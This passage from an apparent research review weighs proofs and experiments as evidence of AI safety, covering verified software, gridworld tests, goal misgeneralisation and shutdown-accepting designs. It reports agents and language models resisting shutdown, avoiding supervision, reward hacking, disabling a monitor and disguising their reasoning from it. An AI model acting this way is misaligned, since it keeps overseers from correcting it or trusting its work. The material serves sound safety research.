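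The printed code proves no theorem about this definition. A lemma on safe exploration only restates a condition already in the definition of a safe policy. According to the text, reward models learned from people's choices provably have complete and transitive preferences, but the code declares this as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Under this axiom, a dataset with a single comparison is sufficient.

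That axiom is false as written. The code calculates a model's preferences from its utilities by default, but someone could override this with preferences that fit the single comparison and rank nothing else. Those preferences are incomplete, which contradicts the axiom. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with this axiom Lean would accept a proof that any robot is safe. A check for non-standard axioms, like the one Anthropic made for Fermat's Last Theorem, would show which theorems depend on the axiom.

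### Lessons from verified software

Software engineers have several decades of experience with the gap between a proof and a working system. Their best-known success in formal verification is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the more usual ratio. Because verification takes so much work, engineers have mostly verified small, critical components such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

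The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly. Assumptions like these can fail. For example, the Rowhammer attack flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, and the usual mathematical model of a processor does not include this effect.

Researchers looking for bugs in verified systems have found encouraging evidence about the proofs themselves. CompCert is a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code, but after about six years of processor time they had found none from the version of CompCert then in development.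 The faults they had found in earlier versions were in places the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for their 16-bit field, because its model of the processor left out the limit.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, the others were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols. Once we have a proof about the warehouse robot, we should therefore look hardest at its sensors, its radio link and the wording of the theorem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also counts how well the verified model matches the implemented system as part of the quality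 of a proof used as safety evidence.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 OSS-Fuzz test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

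OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, a worse ratio than seL4's, but length matters much less when a machine writes the proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

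The guarantee applies only to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. It does not rule out other bugs, so a library could still decode an image incorrectly without crashing. If the warehouse robot's route planner had such a proof, the planner would never crash but could still plan a route to the disabling button.

Proving properties of the compiled code removes one of seL4's original assumptions, that the compiler has no bugs, but the proof then covers only that compiled version. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

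Anthropic's project had an unusually convenient specification, because everyone agrees that a library should not crash and the existing tests already defined what to check. Without these, people have to write and review the specification themselves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this work is now the bottleneck, along with choosing the right model and assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for one cryptographic protocol, even though they can leave the proofs to the checker. A definition of what a warehouse supervisor wants could be longer, and it would be harder to tell whether it was right.

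### Why trained networks are harder

Programmers who write code that does not crash usually have a reason to think it won't, such as a check that stops the program reading past the end of a list, and a proof can follow that reasoning. Training a network produces no such explanation. Nesterov points out that anyone can train a network to tell cats from dogs, but nobody can look at its numbers and explain how it does so. The theorem would also need a formal definition of a cat, which nobody has.

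Even a simple numerical property can be difficult to prove. One common method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose two parts of a network both copy a pixel x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that records only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two copies are equal. If this kind of error doubled at each of 40 layers, the final range would be about a trillion times too wide. Better methods track how the values depend on each other, but they need much more computation.

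In 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had studied software verification before joining Anthropic, offered $1,000 for a proof about a small image classifier. The proof had to establish how much the probability of any digit could change if the last bit of one pixel changed. The classifier had to use a standard design called EfficientNet and recognise handwritten digits with at least 99 percent accuracy. Entrants had until 2023 and could choose the network's weights, but the proof could not involve running the network.

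One reply suggested bounding the change using the sizes of the weights. Hatfield-Dodds was willing to pay half the prize for any non-trivial bound, but wanted a proof about the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Rounding can greatly change a result. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ before adding 1 gives 1.

One clever proposal exploited this rounding. Pixels have whole-number values from 0 to 255, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The first layer would multiply the rescaled values by 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in the format. Pixels with original values of 127 or below would round to 0, and those of 128 or above would round to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which the next step would scale back up to 1, so the rest of the network would receive a pure black-and-white image. Changing a pixel's last bit can turn 126 into 127,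 or 128 into 129, but never 127 into 128, so the largest possible change in any probability would be exactly 0.

Hatfield-Dodds called the assumptions fair and promised to pay if the construction worked, but thought it very unlike any proof we would want for safety. The construction avoids the difficulty by making the network discard the information in question. It also depends on the hardware, since some processors have a fast mode that replaces the tiny numbers it uses with 0. This would make every image black, and the network could no longer recognise digits.

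A theorist in the same discussion answered that researchers could design systems to make proofs easier, instead of starting from systems built only for performance. For example, a rigorous component could approve proposals from an untrusted component only if they came with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that theorems about advanced AI seemed necessary, but not that they would be close to sufficient, and bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040. Claude's 180 million lines weaken the part of this argument that rests on the labour of writing proofs, but they are not evidence about whether a large network has any useful property with a proof of manageable length.

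Current tools can prove more limited results about networks, such as that no sufficiently small change to one particular image will alter the network's answer. For language models, much of the progress has come from checking an agent's actions rather than the model itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that compare these actions with formal rules about the order of events, taking milliseconds per rule. Other monitors estimate the risk of a violation and give warning tens of seconds ahead. Somebody still has to translate people's wishes into such rules, which the survey lists as an unsolved problem.

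### What cryptographers do with conditional proofs

Cryptographers also rely on theorems whose assumptions they cannot prove. They typically use a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Michael Rabin's 1979 proof about factoring is a simple example.

Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose someone has a machine that can reverse this. We can use it to factor n, which is 77 in this example:

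1. Pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give 23 to the machine. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. The machine cannot know which number we picked. Half the time it will return 32 or 45, which are the useful answers.
4. If it returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

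After 20 attempts, the chance of having found no factor is below one in a million. A fast way to read the messages would therefore give us a fast way to factor. The same steps explain why Ron Rivest's attack works. Someone who tricks the user into decrypting 23 and sees the answer, 45, can find the secret primes.

The reduction does not show that factoring is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard for ordinary computers because many capable people have failed for decades to find a fast method. But a large quantum computer could factor quickly, so cryptographers have turned to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

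AI is now helping to test the newer systems. *Formal Verification*, a newsletter article, reports that an Anthropic researcher and Claude developed an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, in a week for about $100,000.

If someone found a faster algorithm for a lattice problem, reductions to that problem would still hold, but they might provide less security than their users thought. Because reductions depend on named problems, experts could quickly work out which systems to re-examine.

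Theorems about alignment state their assumptions, but few of those assumptions have been tested as heavily as the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Thousands of people can try to factor a published number, and anyone can check an answer quickly. Designers could test Nayebi's assumption that a learned truthfulness score is nearly right on every history in a similar way, by publishing the scoring model and paying people to find lies that it scores as true. One clear lie scored as true would refute the assumption for that model. Years of failed attempts would give some reason to believe it, though less than for factoring, because judges would have to agree on what counts as a lie.

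## What experiments in closed environments can establish

Experimenters write the rules of a closed environment, so they can calculate exactly how well an agent behaved rather than having to judge it. They can also repeat a run thousands of times, or move one wall and keep everything else the same. Leike and colleagues chose very small worlds so that learning would be easy and few other things could explain a failure. They treat these worlds as a minimum check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a board of a hundred cells will probably also misbehave in a real warehouse. Good behaviour on the board is much weaker evidence that the algorithm will behave well in the warehouse.

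### A reward the agent sees and a score it does not

*AI Safety Gridworlds* has nine boards, each at most ten cells by ten. The agent typically earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Leike and colleagues sort the boards by whether the visible reward R matches the hidden measure R*. In *specification* problems the two differ, because the reward leaves out something the designers want. In *robustness* problems they match, but the agent may struggle to earn the reward, for instance because a bridge over a lava lake moves by one cell between training and testing.

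The warehouse is a specification problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives its two routes as 8 steps straight through the corridor and 12 steps by way of the button. A robot that walks straight on earns 50 − 8 = 42 if nothing stops it. If it gets stuck, it loses 1 a step until the episode ends, for a total of −100. Walking straight on therefore averages −29, while pressing the button always earns 38. R* counts only the episodes without an interruption, so it ranks walking straight on higher, at 42 to 38.

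On other boards the agent can exploit a mistake in the reward. In the boat race, the agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps. In the tomato garden, the reward depends on how many plants look watered, and the agent can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

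Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on every board. Both became good at collecting R but did badly on R* in the specification problems. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any means of handling a faulty reward. The experiment shows what ordinary reward maximisation leads to on these boards and provides a baseline for later designs.

Researchers have since extended the boards to continuous movement and to language models. Safety Gym, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes alongside the boards, uses simulated robots that receive penalties, separate from their reward, for entering unsafe areas. More recently, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests language models on five of the boards and adds text versions of the same dangers in office tasks such as moving a database.

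Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned all nine boards into text and tested four language models, none among the strongest now available. On one board, crossing a certain tile deducts 30 from the visible reward, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. R* deducts the 30 in every case. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on R*. The models took the short cut across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that always did so would show a gap of 15 between the two scores, so the gap does not show that the models cheated behind the supervisor's back. The prompts also had not mentioned the goal, the rewards or any danger, which makes the result poor evidence of an intention to cheat.

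A good score can mislead in the same way. In the warehouse, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on R*, close to the 42 of a robot that never presses the button. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. The score was correct in that the model did not avoid interruption, but the model might have behaved differently if the tile had been marked with another letter.

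Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but R* did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to quickly find a behavior that earned reward, and they kept to it before they had found the safe route.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a record, we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is

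p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. We can then say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures of 29 clean runs for a bound of 10 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

The rule comes from medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications, or who had not yet had a disaster of their own. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center) argued that statistical testing would take far too long to establish the very low failure rates needed in software on which lives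 depend. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it on one machine for about 340,000 years without a failure.

The bound also depends on what counts as a run. If a robot's policy and its board involve no chance, every run is identical, so n is 1 even after a million runs. By running one trained network on varied boards, we learn about that network. To learn about the training method, we have to train again from new random starting points. Leike and colleagues did this 20 times for each algorithm and board, then discarded the worst quarter of the results to reduce noise. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the discarded runs are the most important ones to include when bounding failures.

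Developers' reports often don't give a number that can be used as n in the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results that AI companies had reported as zero or nearly zero. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can simply be used as n. If a report gives "0%" without the number of runs, no bound can be calculated from it.

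Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists this condition separately from having enough runs, and adds that the agent must have passed because it is safe rather than because it has learned to pass. Adding more runs of the same kind doesn't help meet either of these two conditions.

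Kaur also shows that one well-chosen test can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones. If a test catches 90 percent of unsafe systems and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones, a safe system is nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If an unsafe system instead responds harmfully to one random prompt in 1,000, and a safer one to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to get equally strong evidence. Experimenters who control the whole environment are well placed to build the more informative kind of test, if they know what difference between safe and unsafe systems to look for.

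### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

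Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The experiment has become the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how misalignment can arise. It also shows that a clean test record may be weak evidence of an agent's goal. When the coin is at the end, an agent whose goal is the coin makes the same moves as one whose goal is to go right. Three million clean runs would have bounded the failure rate on such levels at one in a million, but the agent would still have failed once someone moved the coin.

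The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the reward in the boat race. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests with keys. They trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected surplus keys before opening the remaining chests.

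Even in a world this simple, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to identify what the agents were pursuing. An agent that ran to the end of a level could have been heading right or heading for the wall there, and the experiments showed that "heading right" fitted better. They also found that two parts of the same network had learned different goals. The part that chose actions moved the agent right, while the part that predicted future reward had come to associate reward with a location. It is therefore unclear which goal a theorem about "the agent's reward function" should use.

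Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill can be just as hard. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that a goal explain the agent's behaviour better than an aimless policy would, and that the agent's reward be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify how low. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. Anyone reading the tree can see, without further tests, that the agent has learned a route for one particular board. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The work calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck seems a better example of lost skill.

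### Making the difference show up in training

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level then collected coins placed anywhere.

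*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the same corner in all but one maze in 1,000. If the best possible score in any maze is 1, a mouse that always goes to that corner averages at most 0.001 below the best possible average. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may well produce that mouse.

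One remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the mouse has high regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved. If training brings the worst regret down to 0.01, the mouse is within 0.01 of the best score on every mix of mazes available to the adversary. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the high-regret mazes and that the reward is correct in them.

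In experiments on three kinds of maze, ordinary training went wrong unless separating levels made up about 1 percent of the total in one kind and 10 percent in the other two. Training with an adversary usually worked with far fewer. The best version, which could calculate the true maximum score for each maze, worked at every tested proportion above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With no separating levels, it worked only if the adversary could create some. When the adversary had to estimate the maximum score from experience, it could pick the wrong levels, and one such method did worse than ordinary training in the mazes with keys and chests.

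These methods still need someone to supply an environment in which the coin can move. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin without any reward on the new levels, but the agent trained on those levels.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If researchers could predict which goal training produces, they would not need to guess which test to run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each agent learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to seek a second. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects, in all 276 possible pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

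The agents' choices between objects were largely predictable, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 90 percent of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If this holds for larger systems, an agent's latest training task will be an unreliable guide to its goals.

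The details of a result may not carry over even from one maze to another. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Both teams used the same learning algorithm to train neural networks on images of mazes.

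Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a similar failure into a small language model. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, but fell from 40 percent to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

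Training had selected Alice, the character that earned more reward, without erasing the answers from the model. In another version, the labels were years, and training on questions labelled 2025 did not improve answers to those labelled 2026 or 2027. The experiments show that a system can improve on every task in training while getting worse on identical tasks elsewhere, which matters if a model can tell tests from real use. Barzdukas and colleagues designed these failures, so the experiments do not show how often training produces them by accident.

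### When no experiment can separate two goals

Moving the coin helps test whether an agent learned "get the coin" or "go right" because the two goals then require different moves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two goals as ambiguous over a set of environments if they have the same optimal policies in all of them. Any training method that guarantees only optimal behaviour in those environments could produce an agent with either goal, though a test in a new environment may still distinguish the two goals.

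A worse kind of ambiguity arises if we do not know how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π.

For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. By this definition,

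(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly *anti-rational* and always does what it values least. Suppose one warehouse robot values reaching the target at 32 and chooses the action it values most, while another values reaching it at −32 and chooses the action it values least. Both go straight to the target, and they behave alike however we change the board. This is the strongest form of *non-identifiability*, because even complete knowledge of the behaviour in every environment does not determine the goal.

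Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together, and adding two minus signs makes that program only slightly longer. There are also empty explanations, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Such a pair is about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and they argue that a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would be more complicated.

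The ambiguity is harmless in a robot that only ever does what we have seen it do, since both versions deliver the crate. It becomes dangerous when someone infers a goal from behaviour and gives it to a different planner. Suppose a designer watches the supervisor, who sometimes forgets things and gives in to impatience, to infer what the supervisor wants. If the designer gets the sign of the goal wrong and gives that goal to a competent robot, the robot will do the opposite of what the supervisor wants.

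We cannot rule this out by observation alone, so we have to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes. Few people would object to assuming that a supervisor is not systematically trying to fail, but it is harder to say which of the supervisor's choices are mistakes.

### Certifying alignment with a few questions

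With strong enough assumptions, a short test can settle whether a robot is aligned. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) calls a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. The paper assumes that the robot is rational, and that both the human's reward and the robot's are weighted sums of the same known features. It also assumes that the tester knows the human's weights and gets true answers about the robot's weights.

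Take a warehouse with two features, the number of floor tiles and the number of walkway tiles that a robot crosses. People use the walkway, so the supervisor gives each floor tile a weight of −1 and each walkway tile −10. The robot can choose among three routes to the target, and we ignore discounting:

| Route | Floor tiles | Walkway tiles | Value to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way round | 4 | 0 | −4 |
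| Short cut | 1 | 1 | −11 |
| Scenic route | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The way round is best. Let the robot's own weights be a for floor tiles and b for walkway tiles. It prefers the way round to the short cut if 4a > a + b, and to the scenic route if 4a > 6a. The whole test is therefore

3a − b > 0 and −2a > 0.

| Robot's weights (a, b) | 3a − b | −2a | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −10) | 7 | 2 | Takes the way round |
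| (−2, −7) | 1 | 4 | Takes the way round |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 2 | Takes the short cut |
| (1, −10) | 13 | −2 | Takes the scenic route |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Takes any route |

The robot with weights (−2, −7) passes although its weights differ from the supervisor's, because the differences do not change which action it chooses. On larger boards, Brown and colleagues write one such inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one, then remove those that follow from the others. They can do this once and use the same test for every robot.

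The tester can check alignment here without reading the weights, by asking the robot whether it prefers the way round to the short cut and whether it prefers the way round to the scenic route. Watching what the robot does is not enough, because the robot with weights (0, 0) may happen to take the way round today and the short cut tomorrow. Brown and colleagues show that no test made only of questions about the robot's actions can certify exact alignment.

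Assuming that the robot is rational avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result. An anti-rational robot with exactly the supervisor's weights would pass an inspection of its weights, then take the short cut because −11 is the lowest value available.

In experiments on small random boards, tests that used the weights or the robot's preferences made no mistakes, while tests based on its actions sometimes passed a misaligned robot. Brown and colleagues also ran tests in a driving simulator, where the tester had to learn the human's weights from the human's preferences. With a simulated human, one test classified every reward function correctly using six questions. In a pilot study with people, accuracy was 72 percent.

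A certificate for one board may not hold on another. Suppose the way round grows from 4 floor tiles to 9 while the short cut stays the same. The supervisor still prefers the way round, valued at −9, to the short cut, valued at −11. The robot with weights (−2, −7) passed the first test, but it now values the way round at −18 and the short cut at −9, so it takes the short cut through the people.

Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester has to see the robot's complete policy in both, which is easy on a small board but not in a world with 10³⁰ states.

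*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) takes a statistical approach and does not assume a single true reward. It treats human wishes as a large population of requirements and examines whether a system that meets a sample of them will also meet most of the rest. As with the 3/n bound, the guarantee covers only requirements drawn from the same population as the sample, and it does not show whether that population captures what people want.

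## Designs that have both a theorem and an experiment

Researchers have proposed many ways to make agents accept shutdown, but they have rarely proved that a design works and then trained agents to test it. Hudson did both for a method that rewrites an agent's goal, and Thornley and several coauthors did so for a method that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. The proofs apply to agents that optimise perfectly, so only the experiments can show whether training produces agents close to this.

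### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now consists of a move and a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives during the move.
2. Make the agent myopic (γ = 0), so that only its immediate reward counts.
3. Reward each move with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates. Add a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts them.

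An agent that makes move a in state s receives Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses updates and Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts them.

Suppose that walking straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 9 to the warehouse robot. A request comes half the time, so walking straight on and accepting is worth 4.5. The detour to the disabling button is worth 8 whatever the robot would have done about a request, because none can arrive. A bonus of 0.1 gives these rewards:

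| What the robot does | Original value | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on and refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button, would refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Presses the button, would accept | 8 | 8.1 |
| Walks straight on and accepts (intended) | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The intended behaviour moves from last place to first. Without the option of refusing, the robot would compare 8 with 4.5 and go to the button. Once it can refuse without penalty, the detour only loses it a point. Its only remaining reason to resist is that it would lose the target by accepting a request. The third step removes this reason by giving a reward of 9 for walking straight on in either case, so even a tiny bonus is enough to make the robot accept.

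This bonus also avoids a problem with rewarding a robot for shutting down, which can make it pace on the tile until a request comes. The transformed goal rewards the decision to accept, whether or not anyone sends a request, so pacing adds no reward. Even with a bonus of 128, walking straight on and accepting would still score highest, at 137 compared with 136 for the best button route.

In a trained robot, part of the network predicts the values in the third step, and its predictions will contain errors. An error cannot make refusing look better than accepting, because the same prediction goes into both rewards, but it can make the button look better than the direct route, which is ahead by only 1 point.

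With these numbers, refusal also has to succeed at least 78 percent of the time. If it succeeded only 75 percent of the time, walking straight on and refusing would be worth 7.9, and the transformed robot would press the button. The designers therefore have to give the robot an effective way to resist shutdown and rely on the reward to keep the robot from using it.

### What the theorem covers

Hudson's main theorem has two parts. First, the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Second, until the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal can earn as much of the original reward as an agent with the original goal. Only the second part needs Condition 1, which assumes that an action has the same effect on the surroundings whatever the agent's goal.

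Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original measure, and that the agent has no incentive to stop people from overriding an action halfway through. An extension penalises every action that would create an incorrigible agent. It assumes the designers have a list of such actions, which nobody yet knows how to write in full.

The theorem does not protect against ways of blocking requests that lose the robot no reward. If the disabling button lay on the direct route, the robot might walk over it, since doing so would also earn 9.1. Hudson therefore wants the update channel set up so that disrupting it always loses the robot at least a little reward. The problem is worse when disruption increases the reward. Suppose a short cut worth 9.5 runs through the cupboard containing the transmitter, and the robot would knock out the plug on its way. The transformed robot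 would take this route for a reward of 9.6. Its goal would still meet the definition of corrigibility, because the robot would take the same route if requests had no effect on its goal.

### What the trained agents did

The board in Hudson's shutdown experiment has an authorised shutdown tile and an unauthorised one, each with its own button that disables it. The results below come from 64 trained networks per method, on the version where only the authorised tile is active.

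| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Pressed the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 0% |
| Bonus of 2 for shutting down on request | 7.8% | 0% |
| Bonus of 128 for shutting down on request | 9.4% | 0% |
| No option of refusing | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% |

Requests came 90 percent of the time, so the transformed agents accepted essentially all of them. When both tiles were active, 89.1 percent shut down on request, but two of the 64 networks pressed the button that disables authorised requests. The true failure rate on that board could therefore be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

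Most of the agents that could not refuse went to the button, much as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, fewer than one in ten of the agents with a bonus of 128 accepted, although accepting was by far their best policy. Every network had begun with 512 practice episodes in which it always refused, followed by only 1,024 episodes of learning from its own actions. The bonus arrived only when an agent accepted an actual request, so the agents had few chances to discover it. The transformed reward, by contrast, favoured acceptance at every move. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can learn this reward quickly, which the theorem does not address. It is a less fair test of whether the rival rewards would fail after longer training.

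In a second experiment, agents earned a point for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Transformed agents accepted such an update in 95 to 98 percent of test episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 percent for ordinary agents. Agents that had to accept updates learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 fruits per episode under supervision, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. They also collected a third less ripe fruit.

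### The same idea in a prompt

Hudson then tried the idea on three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo). Each received 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass all the tests only by exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking. In the prompt, Hudson ordered the models to exploit the tests and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected their intention.

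When the prompt gave the models the goal of passing the tests without getting caught and a command that disabled the monitor, they used the command 73.4 percent of the time. Hudson then replaced that goal with a verbal version of the transformation, telling the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but to leave it on. The rate fell to 1.0 percent, or two cases in 192. Reward hacking stayed near 92 percent, the same as when the models could not disable the monitor, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

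The models became more corrigible but got no closer to achieving the purpose of the coding tasks. A corrigible agent with a bad goal should behave this way, pursuing the goal openly and letting people stop it. But the experiment is weak evidence for the theorem, because Hudson trained none of the models on the transformed reward, and a model that leaves the monitor on when told to may only be following instructions.

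The models tried to disguise their reasoning in 16.2 percent of cases when they had no way to disable the monitor, and in 0.1 percent under the transformed goal. Most of the change came from Kimi-K2.5, which fell from 42.3 to 0.2 percent. The new goal did not forbid disguise, but a model that reasons as though the monitor were off would gain nothing from it. Another possible explanation is that the original goal told the models not to get caught, and the new one dropped those words. Testing a third prompt that only instructed the models to leave the monitor on would help to show whether the "as though" wording made a difference.

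### Having no preference about length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes designing agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of an agent, up to its shutdown. The agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Here an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

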